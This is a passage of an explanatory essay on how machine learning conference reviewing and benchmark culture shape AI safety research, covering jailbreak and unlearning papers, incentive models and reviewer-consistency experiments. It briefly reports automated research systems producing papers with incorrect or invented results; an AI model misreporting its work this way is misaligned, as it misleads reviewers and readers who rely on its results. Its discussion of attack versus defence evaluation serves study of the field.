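# How machine learning's publication incentives shape AI safety research

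## How machine learning papers are judged and what a benchmark adds

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas most other sciences use journals. Three annual conferences are the most influential: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Much academic work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, appears at the same three conferences. A paper on bypassing a chatbot's safeguards therefore competes for a place with a paper on faster image recognition, under the same rules.

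Some researchers complain that these rules have distorted safety research. They say many papers appeared on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) and unlearning (making a model lose something it has learned) because those topics suit the conferences, while few people re-checked published results or built defences that keep working. The number of jailbreak papers can't show that the conferences caused this, since people may write about jailbreaks because jailbreaks matter.

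### From submission to decision

The three conferences work in much the same way, so this section uses NeurIPS 2026 as the example. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for telling authors the result. The handbook that NeurIPS (2026) issues to authors and reviewers describes the steps in between. A paper has at most nine pages of main text and omits its authors' names, so that reviewers do not know whose work they are reading. Reviewers, most of whom also submit papers, bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. An area chair, who is a more senior researcher, oversees a batch of papers and recommends whether to accept or reject each one.

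Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, then an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who choose 3, "fairly confident", state that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details, and only those who choose 5 state that they did. Reviewers do not have to read the appendices. They can therefore follow the rules while reading only the nine-page main text and judging whether the evidence looks right.

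Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first summary and roughly sorts the paper into one of three groups: heading for rejection, in need of clarification, or (for a few) certain to be accepted. If a paper needs clarification, the chair lists the questions that will decide the outcome. NeurIPS gives chairs two examples: a wrong proof that invalidates the main theorem, and "a critical baseline that is missing", a baseline being an existing method that a new one is compared with. The authors then answer in writing, which is called the rebuttal. They may report new results but may not upload a revised paper. The reviewers and the chair discuss the answer, first with the authors and then without them, and the chair and a senior area chair decide whether to accept the paper. Journals often invite authors to revise and resubmit, but a conference only accepts or rejects, and authors commonly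 submit a rejected paper to the next conference.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per paper and four per reviewer, according to its chairs' retrospective on the year's reviewing (ICLR, 2026). The chairs removed 779 papers for breaking rules, authors withdrew 5,042, and 5,355 were accepted. ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is the share of all submissions, but it accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. Anyone comparing acceptance rates between topics needs to know which rate is being used, because authors who receive poor reviews often withdraw.

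ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers. In its latest full count, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575, or 24.5%, which its program chairs describe as on par with earlier years in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ICLR's submissions rose 68% in a year, from the 11,603 given in its 2026 fact sheet, while its list of reviewers grew 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, also complain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the supply of good reviewers has not kept up.

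Acceptance matters because people outside the conference use it to measure researchers. Many doctoral students need publications to finish, employers read the list of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers on a candidate's CV, and grant applicants offer the same list as a track record. The value of one more paper is hard to estimate and surely varies by country and department, but people's behaviour suggests that it is high. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers publicly before the decision, so a rejected paper can still find readers, and its authors lose mostly the credential. To deter gross negligence in reviewing, the organisers threaten to reject the reviewers' own papers. ICML's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, object in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* to "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme. For 2027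 ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers, which suggests that some authors were approaching that number.

A leak at ICLR 2026 was a harsher sign of the stakes. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR soon received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The chairs found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. Still, that year's scores did not come out of an ordinary discussion, which matters to anyone using them as data.

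### Benchmarks, and the terms of safety research

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods by number. The best score so far is called the state of the art. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the computational linguist Mark Liberman, who described a "common task framework" of public data, an agreed scoring function and competing methods. In the statistician David Donoho's stricter version, a referee runs every entry on test data that the competitors never see. Donoho counts this arrangement among the main reasons for machine learning's success. The scores let a newcomer rank methods quickly and expose methods that don't work, however well their papers are written.

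Kutz and colleagues want physicists and engineers to adopt the framework, but they also criticize how it is used. They think machine learning has perhaps put so much weight on the state of the art that people discount a method over a fraction of a percentage point. They also object to benchmarks on which researchers test their own methods on data they can already see. To illustrate the problem, they trained a neural network 1,000 times on the same curve-fitting problem, changing only the random numbers it started from. The runs fitted the training data about equally well. On a wider range of inputs, some of them outside the training data, the error ranged from about 29 in the best run to 185 in the worst, with an average of about 67. A researcher who reported only the best run would more than halve the apparent error compared with the average, without improving the method. The spread is larger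 than one would expect on most benchmarks, because Kutz and colleagues chose a case where the network has to predict far outside its training data, but the gains that most papers claim are also small.

AI safety researchers adopted machine learning's conferences and its use of benchmarks. Much of their work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Other models stay on a company's servers, and outsiders can only send them questions. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak method by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge decides the attack worked. The judge may be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model, and its mistakes affect the score.

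Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Evaluating it requires two scores, one on a forget set of material the model should lose and one on a retain set of material it should keep. Without the retain set, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to make the model useless.

The table below gives invented results for a new jailbreak method on an imaginary benchmark of 100 harmful requests, with two imaginary open-weight models.

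| Method | Attack success rate, model A | Attack success rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Older baseline | 41% | 22% |
| Previous state of the art | 58% | 35% |
| New method | 63% | 39% |

A paper with this table would claim a new state of the art on both models, and the table would appear to support the claim. The new method leads by five requests out of 100 on model A and four on model B. If the two methods' results on model A were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, so luck could easily produce a gap of five. (Both methods face the same requests, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise.) The order could also be reversed by a judge that misreads a handful of answers, or by authors spending a month tuning their own method and an afternoon on the older one. A reviewer can read the bottom row in a few seconds but would have to run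 the baselines to find out whether they were tested fairly.

### Four mechanisms, and what would count as evidence

The complaint about safety research combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an author's payoff as the benefit of acceptance times its probability, minus the cost of the research. This formula helps to distinguish the claims. Cheap experiments lower the cost, while reviewers' taste for numbers and for novelty changes the probability of acceptance. The supposed advantage of attacks over defences could come from either the cost or the probability.

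A student with a single graphics processor can test an attack on a small open-weight model, while an experiment that requires training a large model from scratch is beyond most university budgets. If cost determines which topics researchers choose, papers should cluster on the few small models that everyone can run, work on a topic should increase soon after suitable models appear, and expensive questions should get few papers even when researchers call them important. Expensive topics with many academic papers would be evidence against this explanation, as would cheap topics that are neglected. Replication already appears to be one of those neglected topics, since re-running someone else's published jailbreak on the same model costs no more than developing a new one, and usually less. Low cost may therefore help explain why there are many jailbreak papers, but it can't explain why there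 are few replications.

The official rules partly support the claim that reviewers demand numerical comparisons. NeurIPS gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper. But it also tells area chairs that new approaches cannot match the state of the art at first, that not every paper needs extensive experiments, and that unfashionable subjects often fail to get fair treatment. The last point describes what happens in practice, which the organisers are in a position to know. Instructions, however, are evidence of what organisers want, and reviewers may not follow them. Better evidence would be reviews that keep asking for more baselines, or an experiment in which reviewers score two versions of a paper that differ only in whether the method wins. If the scores barely differed, that would count against the claim. Even if reviewers do ask for comparisons,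 this would push authors towards small increments only if reviewers also insisted that the new method win.

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method and that insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. Authors can now label a paper "Negative Results", but only if the finding runs counter to a popularly held understanding. None of the five available labels is for replication, and the handbook's example of a strong reject is a paper with "well-known results". So a replication that confirms a famous claim has no obvious place in the main programme, unlike one that overturns it, even though the confirmation would be useful. However, NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026) page lists a separate call for reproducibility work, and since October 2024 ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language-processing conferences, has let authors report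 reviewers who call a paper "not novel" without citing anything.

Novelty would appear to crowd out replication if reviewers rejected replications more often than comparable papers and cited lack of novelty as the reason. If they accepted replications at the usual rate, that would weaken the claim. But researchers may rarely submit replications, which could mean that they expect rejection or that they find the work dull. Rejected papers are also hard to study because NeurIPS publishes their reviews only if the authors agree, and there is no record of replications that nobody wrote.

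There is a real asymmetry behind the claim that attacks are easier to publish than robust defences. An attack paper needs to show that something works once, on some models. A defence, meaning a change to a model or system that should prevent a whole class of attacks, has to hold against attacks that its designers haven't thought of. The demanding way to test a defence is an adaptive evaluation, in which the attackers know the design and adjust to it, and the easier way is a static test against a fixed list of known attacks. The asymmetry between attacks and defences would exist even if there were no conferences. Publication incentives would be at fault only if reviewers favoured attacks over defences of equal quality, or favoured a defence with a high score on a static test over one with a modest score under adaptive evaluation.

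Counts of attack and defence papers are therefore weak evidence for or against a problem with how conferences judge them. Attacks would far outnumber defences if they were merely easier to carry out. Roughly equal numbers would not rule out a problem either, if most of the published defences later failed under adaptive evaluation. The problem would then be mainly that reviewers accept defences without a hard test, rather than that there are too few defence papers.

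## What models of research incentives predict

The complaint about safety research depends on a view of how people respond to rewards. Economists and researchers who study science have expressed versions of that view in equations, which make the assumptions behind each result explicit. Nobody built these models to explain jailbreak papers, so applying them to safety research takes some interpretation, and many of their quantities are guesses.

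### Rewarding the task that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks when only some of them have measurable results. Its running example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Economists had mostly modelled workers with a single task, where a bonus can only change how much people work. When two tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus also changes how people divide their time.

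In the two-task version, the employer sees a noisy measure of effort on task 1 and nothing at all of effort on task 2. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a bonus, b, for each unit of measured performance. The bonus that is best for the two of them together is

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The Cs describe how quickly effort becomes tiring, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on task 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit on task 1. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the neglected work. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

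As an invented example, suppose an extra unit of effort on raising a benchmark score is worth 10 to science, an extra unit spent checking old results is worth 12, and each unit of benchmark work displaces half a unit of checking. If we ignore noise, the right bonus for benchmark work is 10 − 12/2 = 4. If checking were worth 20, the right bonus would be zero, even if the benchmark measured progress perfectly.

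Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if a job is worthless unless the worker does the unmeasured part, and the worker can move hours freely between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people like working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage puts in some hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, leads the worker to spend all their hours on it.

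In academic publishing, by contrast, hiring committees, funders and conferences each reward papers for their own reasons, and nobody sets the total reward. The theory therefore isn't enough to conclude that publication rewards are too strong, but it does imply that the rate at which benchmark work displaces other work is worth examining.

The displacement rate could be negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, the formula gives a larger optimal bonus for the measured one. Benchmark work may be partly like this, because an author who compares a new jailbreak with an older one has to re-test the older one, though perhaps not very carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence from business. For example, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. They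 have no data on researchers, and without an estimate of the displacement rate it is hard to say how much their result should worry us about machine learning.

### The case for shared metrics

The same formula gives a reason to want good benchmarks. A noisy measure should carry a weak reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a measure workers can manipulate has much the same effect as a noisy one. The strict form of the common task framework addresses both problems. A referee scores each model on hidden test data, so authors can't keep retraining until they get a lucky run.

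Without a common task, authors choose their own data, baselines and scoring rule, and readers have little idea which method is better. Kutz and colleagues think much of the work on machine learning for physical systems has this problem, with vague claims that one method succeeds where another fails and no fair test between them. Jailbreak research would have the same problem if every paper used its own list of harmful requests and its own judge.

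Comparable results also accumulate. Liberman, the linguist who named the framework, argued that scores on a common task often improve at a steady percentage rate until they reach a ceiling set by the quality of the data. Small gains are more useful in such a field because the next group can build on them. Common tasks also let in outsiders, who don't need to collect data or know the subject well to try a method. In the best-known case, Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how its users would rate films. Kutz and colleagues want competitors to publish their code along with their scores so that others can reproduce the results.

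This case seems strong in theory, but the historical evidence for it is looser. Speech recognition and computer vision improved enormously after adopting common tasks, but they also got much more data and computing power, and no comparable field had those without benchmarks. A referee also doesn't help with whatever the score leaves out. Kutz and colleagues say that a common task cannot be used to judge mathematical rigour, and that a new idea can hardly compete at once with a method refined over two decades. They propose giving each method many scores, for forecasting, reconstruction, coping with noisy data and so on. In terms of the formula, this moves some work from the unmeasured task to the measured one. An unlearning benchmark does the same when it adds a retain set to a forget set. It is harder to see what score would reward someone for noticing that a benchmark measures the wrong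 thing.

### How weak methods spread without anyone cheating

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers respond to a bonus. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that poor methods can spread by a process like natural selection, even if no researcher responds to incentives. Laboratories differ in their methods, and poor methods can produce more papers. Laboratories with more papers place more students in jobs, where the students keep using the methods they were taught. As a result, the average quality of methods can fall even if everyone is honest.

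The model simulates 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect and starts at 0.8, and a level of effort, e, which ranges from 1 to 100 and starts at 75. Effort takes time, so at each step a laboratory begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). But effort also makes false positives less likely. A study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

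At an effort of 75, the false-positive rate is 5%. Out of 100 new hypotheses, the laboratory correctly confirms 8 of the 10 true ones and wrongly confirms 4.5 of the 90 false ones, so it publishes 12.5 papers, 36% of which are wrong. At an effort of 1, the false-positive rate is 67%, and the laboratory publishes 68 papers per 100 hypotheses, 88% of which are wrong. It also finishes studies faster, so over the same period it publishes almost nine times as many papers as it would at an effort of 75.

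In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one of the older laboratories closes after each step. The most successful of ten laboratories drawn at random then founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with occasional small random changes. With power held fixed and effort free to vary, effort fell and most published findings became false.

They then tested whether replication could solve the problem, under assumptions that favored it. Journals published every replication, a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when they forced half of all studies to be replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. They suggest that unless others re-test nearly everything several times, some careless laboratories avoid being caught and outcompete the rest.

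One of these results turned out to be wrong when Kohrt replicated the simulation for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023). He rebuilt it from the written description, without looking at the original code or talking to Smaldino and McElreath, who joined the project later. Most of the results matched, except in the run where laboratories could choose how much replication to do. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that replication rose slowly from 1% to about 8% of studies, but in Kohrt's version it rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. The original program had always used the starting rate, so a laboratory's own rate never affected its success. Smaldino and McElreath accepted the error in a 2023 correction and said that the article's conclusions stood.

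I think the corrected result is more interesting than the original. A replication always gets a reward of 0.5, while a careful laboratory's new study gets 1 only one time in eight, so replicating has four times the expected reward. But journals publish replications whatever they find, so replicators have no reason to do them carefully, and their effort falls. Once it has fallen far enough, a new study yields a positive result about two times in three and has a higher expected reward than a replication. Rewarding people for the number of replications they do could therefore produce many bad ones.

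Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although psychologists have been asking for more power since 1962. Selection could explain this, but so could lack of money or misunderstanding of statistical power, and Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. They also cite evidence of competition on paper counts at the French research agency CNRS, where newly hired evolutionary biologists had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

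Other parts of the model are less well supported. Smaldino and McElreath say that nobody can currently calculate the share of hypotheses that are true, and they do not measure how faithfully students copy their supervisors' methods. The model also assumes that negative results are never published, an approximation that affects its results. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) relaxed this assumption in a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*. Most machine learning papers don't test hypotheses in the way the model describes. The closest equivalent to the model's "effort" is probably repeating runs with different random seeds and tuning the baselines properly. Both take time and usually make a new method look less impressive, so the argument seems to apply to machine learning, though the model's numerical results don't.

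### The game between authors and reviewers

Journals in that simulation never change how they judge papers, whereas Liu and colleagues let authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful review and proxy review, which means judging a paper by easily observed signs of merit instead of checking its claims. Both kinds of work can be sound, and a reviewer who uses AI can still review carefully.

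Let y be the share of reviews that are proxy reviews. An author's payoff is

payoff = B × p(y) − c, where p(y) = (1 − y) × p(careful) + y × p(proxy)

B is the value of an acceptance, c is the cost of the work and p is the chance of acceptance. Now use the subscript a for acceptance-oriented work and e for exploratory work. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the advantage of acceptance-oriented work:

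advantage = α + β × y

α = (cₑ − cₐ) + B × [pₐ(careful) − pₑ(careful)]

β = B × {[pₐ(proxy) − pₑ(proxy)] − [pₐ(careful) − pₑ(careful)]}

So α is the advantage when all review is careful, and β is how much the advantage grows as proxy review takes over.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an acceptance adds 10 to a researcher's payoff, acceptance-oriented work subtracts 1, and exploratory work subtracts 3. Careful reviewers accept 15% of acceptance-oriented papers and 40% of exploratory ones, while proxy reviewers accept 35% and 20%. Then α = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and β = 10 × (0.15 + 0.25) = 4. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is zero at y = 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125, so this work has the higher expected payoff once more than 12.5% of reviews are proxy reviews.

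| Share of proxy reviews | Acceptance-oriented: chance of acceptance | Payoff | Exploratory: chance of acceptance | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.50 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 12.5% | 17.5% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.50 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 100% | 35% | 2.50 | 20% | −1.00 |

The threshold is low because exploratory work takes so many more resources. At 12.5%, an exploratory paper is still more than twice as likely to be accepted, but its author is no better off for having written it.

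A safety researcher with a new defence might have to choose between two ways of testing it. A static test against a list of known attacks is quick and tends to produce a high score, which a proxy reviewer will like. An adaptive evaluation takes longer and usually produces a lower score. A careful reviewer would value the adaptive evaluation more, but a proxy reviewer may see only the lower score.

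Reviewers have a threshold too. If x is the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work, Liu and colleagues write the advantage of proxy review as γ + κx. This is the time it saves minus the value of careful judgment to the reviewer and any other disadvantages of reviewing by proxy. The time saved grows with x if acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers or papers that are harder to check. In the invented example, suppose proxy review saves one unit of effort per paper, the load rises from 3 papers when no authors do acceptance-oriented work to 5 when all do, and careful reviewing is worth 4 units to the reviewer. The advantage of proxy review is then −1 + 2x, which is positive when more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

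Below both thresholds, exploratory work and careful review make each other worthwhile, and the community drifts towards having only those. Above both, it drifts towards acceptance-oriented work and proxy review. These are the only two stable outcomes. A community above one threshold and below the other can end up at either, depending on its exact position and on whether authors or reviewers adjust faster. Once everyone is at the proxy outcome, an author who switches to exploratory work sees their payoff fall from 2.5 to −1, and a reviewer who switches to careful review is worse off by one unit of effort. Nobody therefore gains by switching first, even though they might all prefer the other outcome. Liu and colleagues also model audits and rewards for careful reviewers as ways to leave the proxy outcome.

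Whether the proxy outcome is bad for science depends on a further assumption about what the papers are worth, which Liu and colleagues keep separate from the rest of the game. In their illustration, 65% of papers are accepted under both outcomes. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, science gets 40% less from the proxy outcome, and a count of publications would not reveal the loss. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the proxy outcome is better for science.

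By making papers easier to produce, AI can move a healthy community into the proxy outcome. In the invented example, suppose AI halves the cost parameter for acceptance-oriented work to 0.5 and leaves the one for exploratory work at 3. Then α rises to zero, and any proxy review gives acceptance-oriented work the higher payoff. AI can also let authors write more papers. When Liu and colleagues doubled the output of acceptance-oriented authors, using their own illustrative numbers, the careful outcome stopped being stable and both of the starting points they tried ended in the proxy outcome, without reviewing having to get worse first. More papers can also mean more work for each reviewer, which makes proxy review more tempting.

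But these predictions assume that AI mainly helps with acceptance-oriented work. If it halved both costs in the example, the gap between them would shrink from 2 to 1 and the threshold would rise from 12.5% to 37.5%, making the careful outcome safer. AI that made papers quicker to check would also help, because reviewers would save less through proxy review. Liu and colleagues cite evaluations in which automated research systems produced convincing papers with wrong numbers. One evaluation found incorrect or invented results in four of seven manuscripts from AI Scientist. AI has improved a great deal since that early system, so I wouldn't put much weight on that result.

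My main doubt is whether careful reviewers favour exploratory work enough to make up for the extra effort it takes. The two stable outcomes exist only if they do, which in the example requires a lead of more than 20 percentage points in acceptance rate. If careful reviewers accepted 30% of exploratory papers instead of 40%, acceptance-oriented work would be the better choice for researchers even with no proxy review, and making reviewers more careful would not bring exploration back. This is plausible. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores.

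Liu and colleagues acknowledge that little of their game has been measured. The number of reviews at ICLR is known, but not how much checking reviewers skip when they have more to do. One study estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several conferences, but this does not distinguish reviewers who used AI to polish their own judgments from those who let it judge for them. The closest thing to a measurement of proxy acceptance is a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, but the papers were designed to fool them and no real conference was involved. Estimating β would require comparing how both kinds of work do under both kinds of review. Liu and colleagues know of no such comparison, and they consider the scientific value of papers the hardest quantity to measure.

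The simple version of the game also has no limit on acceptances, whereas NeurIPS and ICLR accept roughly a quarter of submissions. When Liu and colleagues added a limit, a community that started near the careful outcome kept its careful reviewers, but about a quarter of its authors still did acceptance-oriented work.

### Why "this can fail" is easier to establish than "this does not fail"

The discussion so far has not distinguished attacks from defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counts more attack papers than defence papers in surveys of the field and argues that the two make different kinds of claim. One working example is enough to prove an attack claim, but readers take a defence claim to cover every attack.

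If a researcher has ten independent ideas for an attack and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If a defence has an independent 90% chance of resisting each of ten attacks, the chance that it resists all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. So someone with mediocre ideas for attacks is far more likely to get a paper than someone with a fairly good defence. To have the same 89% chance, the defence would have to resist each attack with a probability of nearly 99%.

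The independence assumption exaggerates the gap. One person's ten ideas tend to resemble each other, and if they all worked or failed together, the attacker's chance would drop to 20%. Similarly, a defence that resisted either every attack or none would resist them all 90% of the time. Adaptive evaluation widens the gap, since attackers who know the design should succeed in more than 10% of attempts. I expect the true gap to be smaller than 89% against 35% in most cases, but still large.

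Reviewers' standards also matter. The defence in the example stops nine attacks out of ten on average, which may be well worth having, but reviewers who insist that it stop all ten would reject it about two times in three. They have a reason to insist, because a real attacker can try all ten methods and needs only one to work. But a defence that makes attacks slower or more expensive can still be useful, and an author can claim just that. If reviewers accepted these narrower claims, defences would be at less of a disadvantage, though they would still be harder to build than attacks.

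Zhang describes several other differences that work in the same direction. Every new model gives attackers another target, so applying a known technique to it can count as novel. Defenders have to show that their method keeps the model useful, and sometimes that it doesn't weaken another protection. A university laboratory can often demonstrate a weakness, while making a deployed system robust can be an industrial project. People also tend to remember an attack as a discovery about how systems work, even after it stops working, and to treat a defence as a temporary repair.

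Most of this argument rests on Zhang's reading of surveys of the field, some of which document weak evaluation in particular areas. Its description of the work involved seems right to me. The claim about reputation has less support, and Zhang's evidence doesn't show that reviewers would prefer an attack paper to an equally good defence paper. Zhang also considers the objection that attacks deserve more attention while researchers still don't understand the main threats.

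Companies have good reasons to protect their models and few reasons to publish how they do it. Zhang cites a survey that reports no known industry defences against several kinds of model theft. Some defences may therefore be in use without any paper describing them.

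## What reviewers reward: experiments, review texts and surveys

Models of how authors and reviewers behave depend on guesses about what reviewers prefer. The best check would be to give reviewers versions of the same paper that differ only in whether the benchmark gain is one point or ten. Large experiments on reviewing at machine learning conferences have varied other things, such as the committee or the rules on using AI.

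### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They look back at the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with a tenth of their submissions, without telling the committees that a second copy existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

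| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement to expect from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but a paper that one of them accepted had only about an even chance of acceptance by the other. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the growth had made decisions noisier.

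Cortes and Lawrence think the noise comes mostly from differences of opinion. They split each 2014 score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw, the reviewer's leniency, and that reviewer's own view of the paper. Once they removed leniency, the other two parts had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation came from views that the other reviewers did not share. They point out that novelty is a more subjective criterion than rigour. That may well explain some of the disagreement, but they analysed only one overall score per review, so they couldn't measure how much.

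The 2021 chairs also asked area chairs about the papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of the answers, the area chair considered the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement, and in 45% the area chair stood by the original decision. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as very similar earlier work. So whether a paper counts as novel depends partly on whether one of its few reviewers happens to know of similar earlier work.

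Since only the committee changed, neither experiment can show whether reviewers favour large gains or new ideas. The experiments do show that a paper's merits only partly determine whether it is accepted, which affects incentives. An author who resubmits a rejected paper unchanged has perhaps a one-in-seven chance of getting in, and an author with five papers that took little work gets more tries than an author with one that took a lot. The 2021 figures may be slightly off, because some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had given them better scores. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward should be weak when the measure is noisy. Cortes and Lawrence similarly conclude from their data that the community should put less weight on top conference papers when it judges researchers. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores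 and later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, low scores did go with fewer citations, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### Positive results

Medicine has an experiment much closer to the one that machine learning lacks. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial that differed only in the main finding. One version had a positive result, the other found no difference between treatments, and both contained planted errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each judged one version. They recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. They found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the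 other. They also scored the positive version's methods section higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two sections were identical.

A trial that finds no difference is something like a new method that only matches its baseline. If machine learning reviewers behave as the orthopaedic reviewers did, they could raise doubts about a defence's design when it scores modestly that they wouldn't raise if it scored highly. The size of the effect would probably differ, because the orthopaedic reviewers recommended nearly everything, whereas machine learning conferences reject about three papers in four. Emerson and colleagues also compared a positive finding with no difference, so their trial can't show whether reviewers favour large gains over small ones.

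Evidence from real submissions is weaker. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed reports of controlled trials submitted to one medical journal, *JAMA*. After adjustment for study characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with both no bias and odds nearly twice as high.

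Computer scientists have also experimented on their own reviewers. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, showed some participants a flawed version of a paper and corrected it after the first review, to test whether people cling to their initial scores. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested whether the first argument in a discussion has too much influence. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, padded reviews with empty text, and people rated the padded reviews as better. None of these experiments varied the size of a benchmark gain, but the anchoring trial shows that researchers can give reviewers two versions of one machine learning paper, so a trial of benchmark gains seems practical.

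### Highly novel proposals

The best evidence that reviewers mark down very novel work also comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition for endocrine disease research at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the university's researchers, including some who didn't work on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

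Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the fraction of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical research. A librarian assigned the terms from the standard medical index, about 12 per proposal. A proposal that applied a familiar drug to a familiar disease would score low, while one that borrowed a technique nobody had used in the field would score high.

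In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores (2.6). But the relationship was curved. Scores rose with novelty at the low end, and most of the overall fall came from the most novel fifth of proposals.

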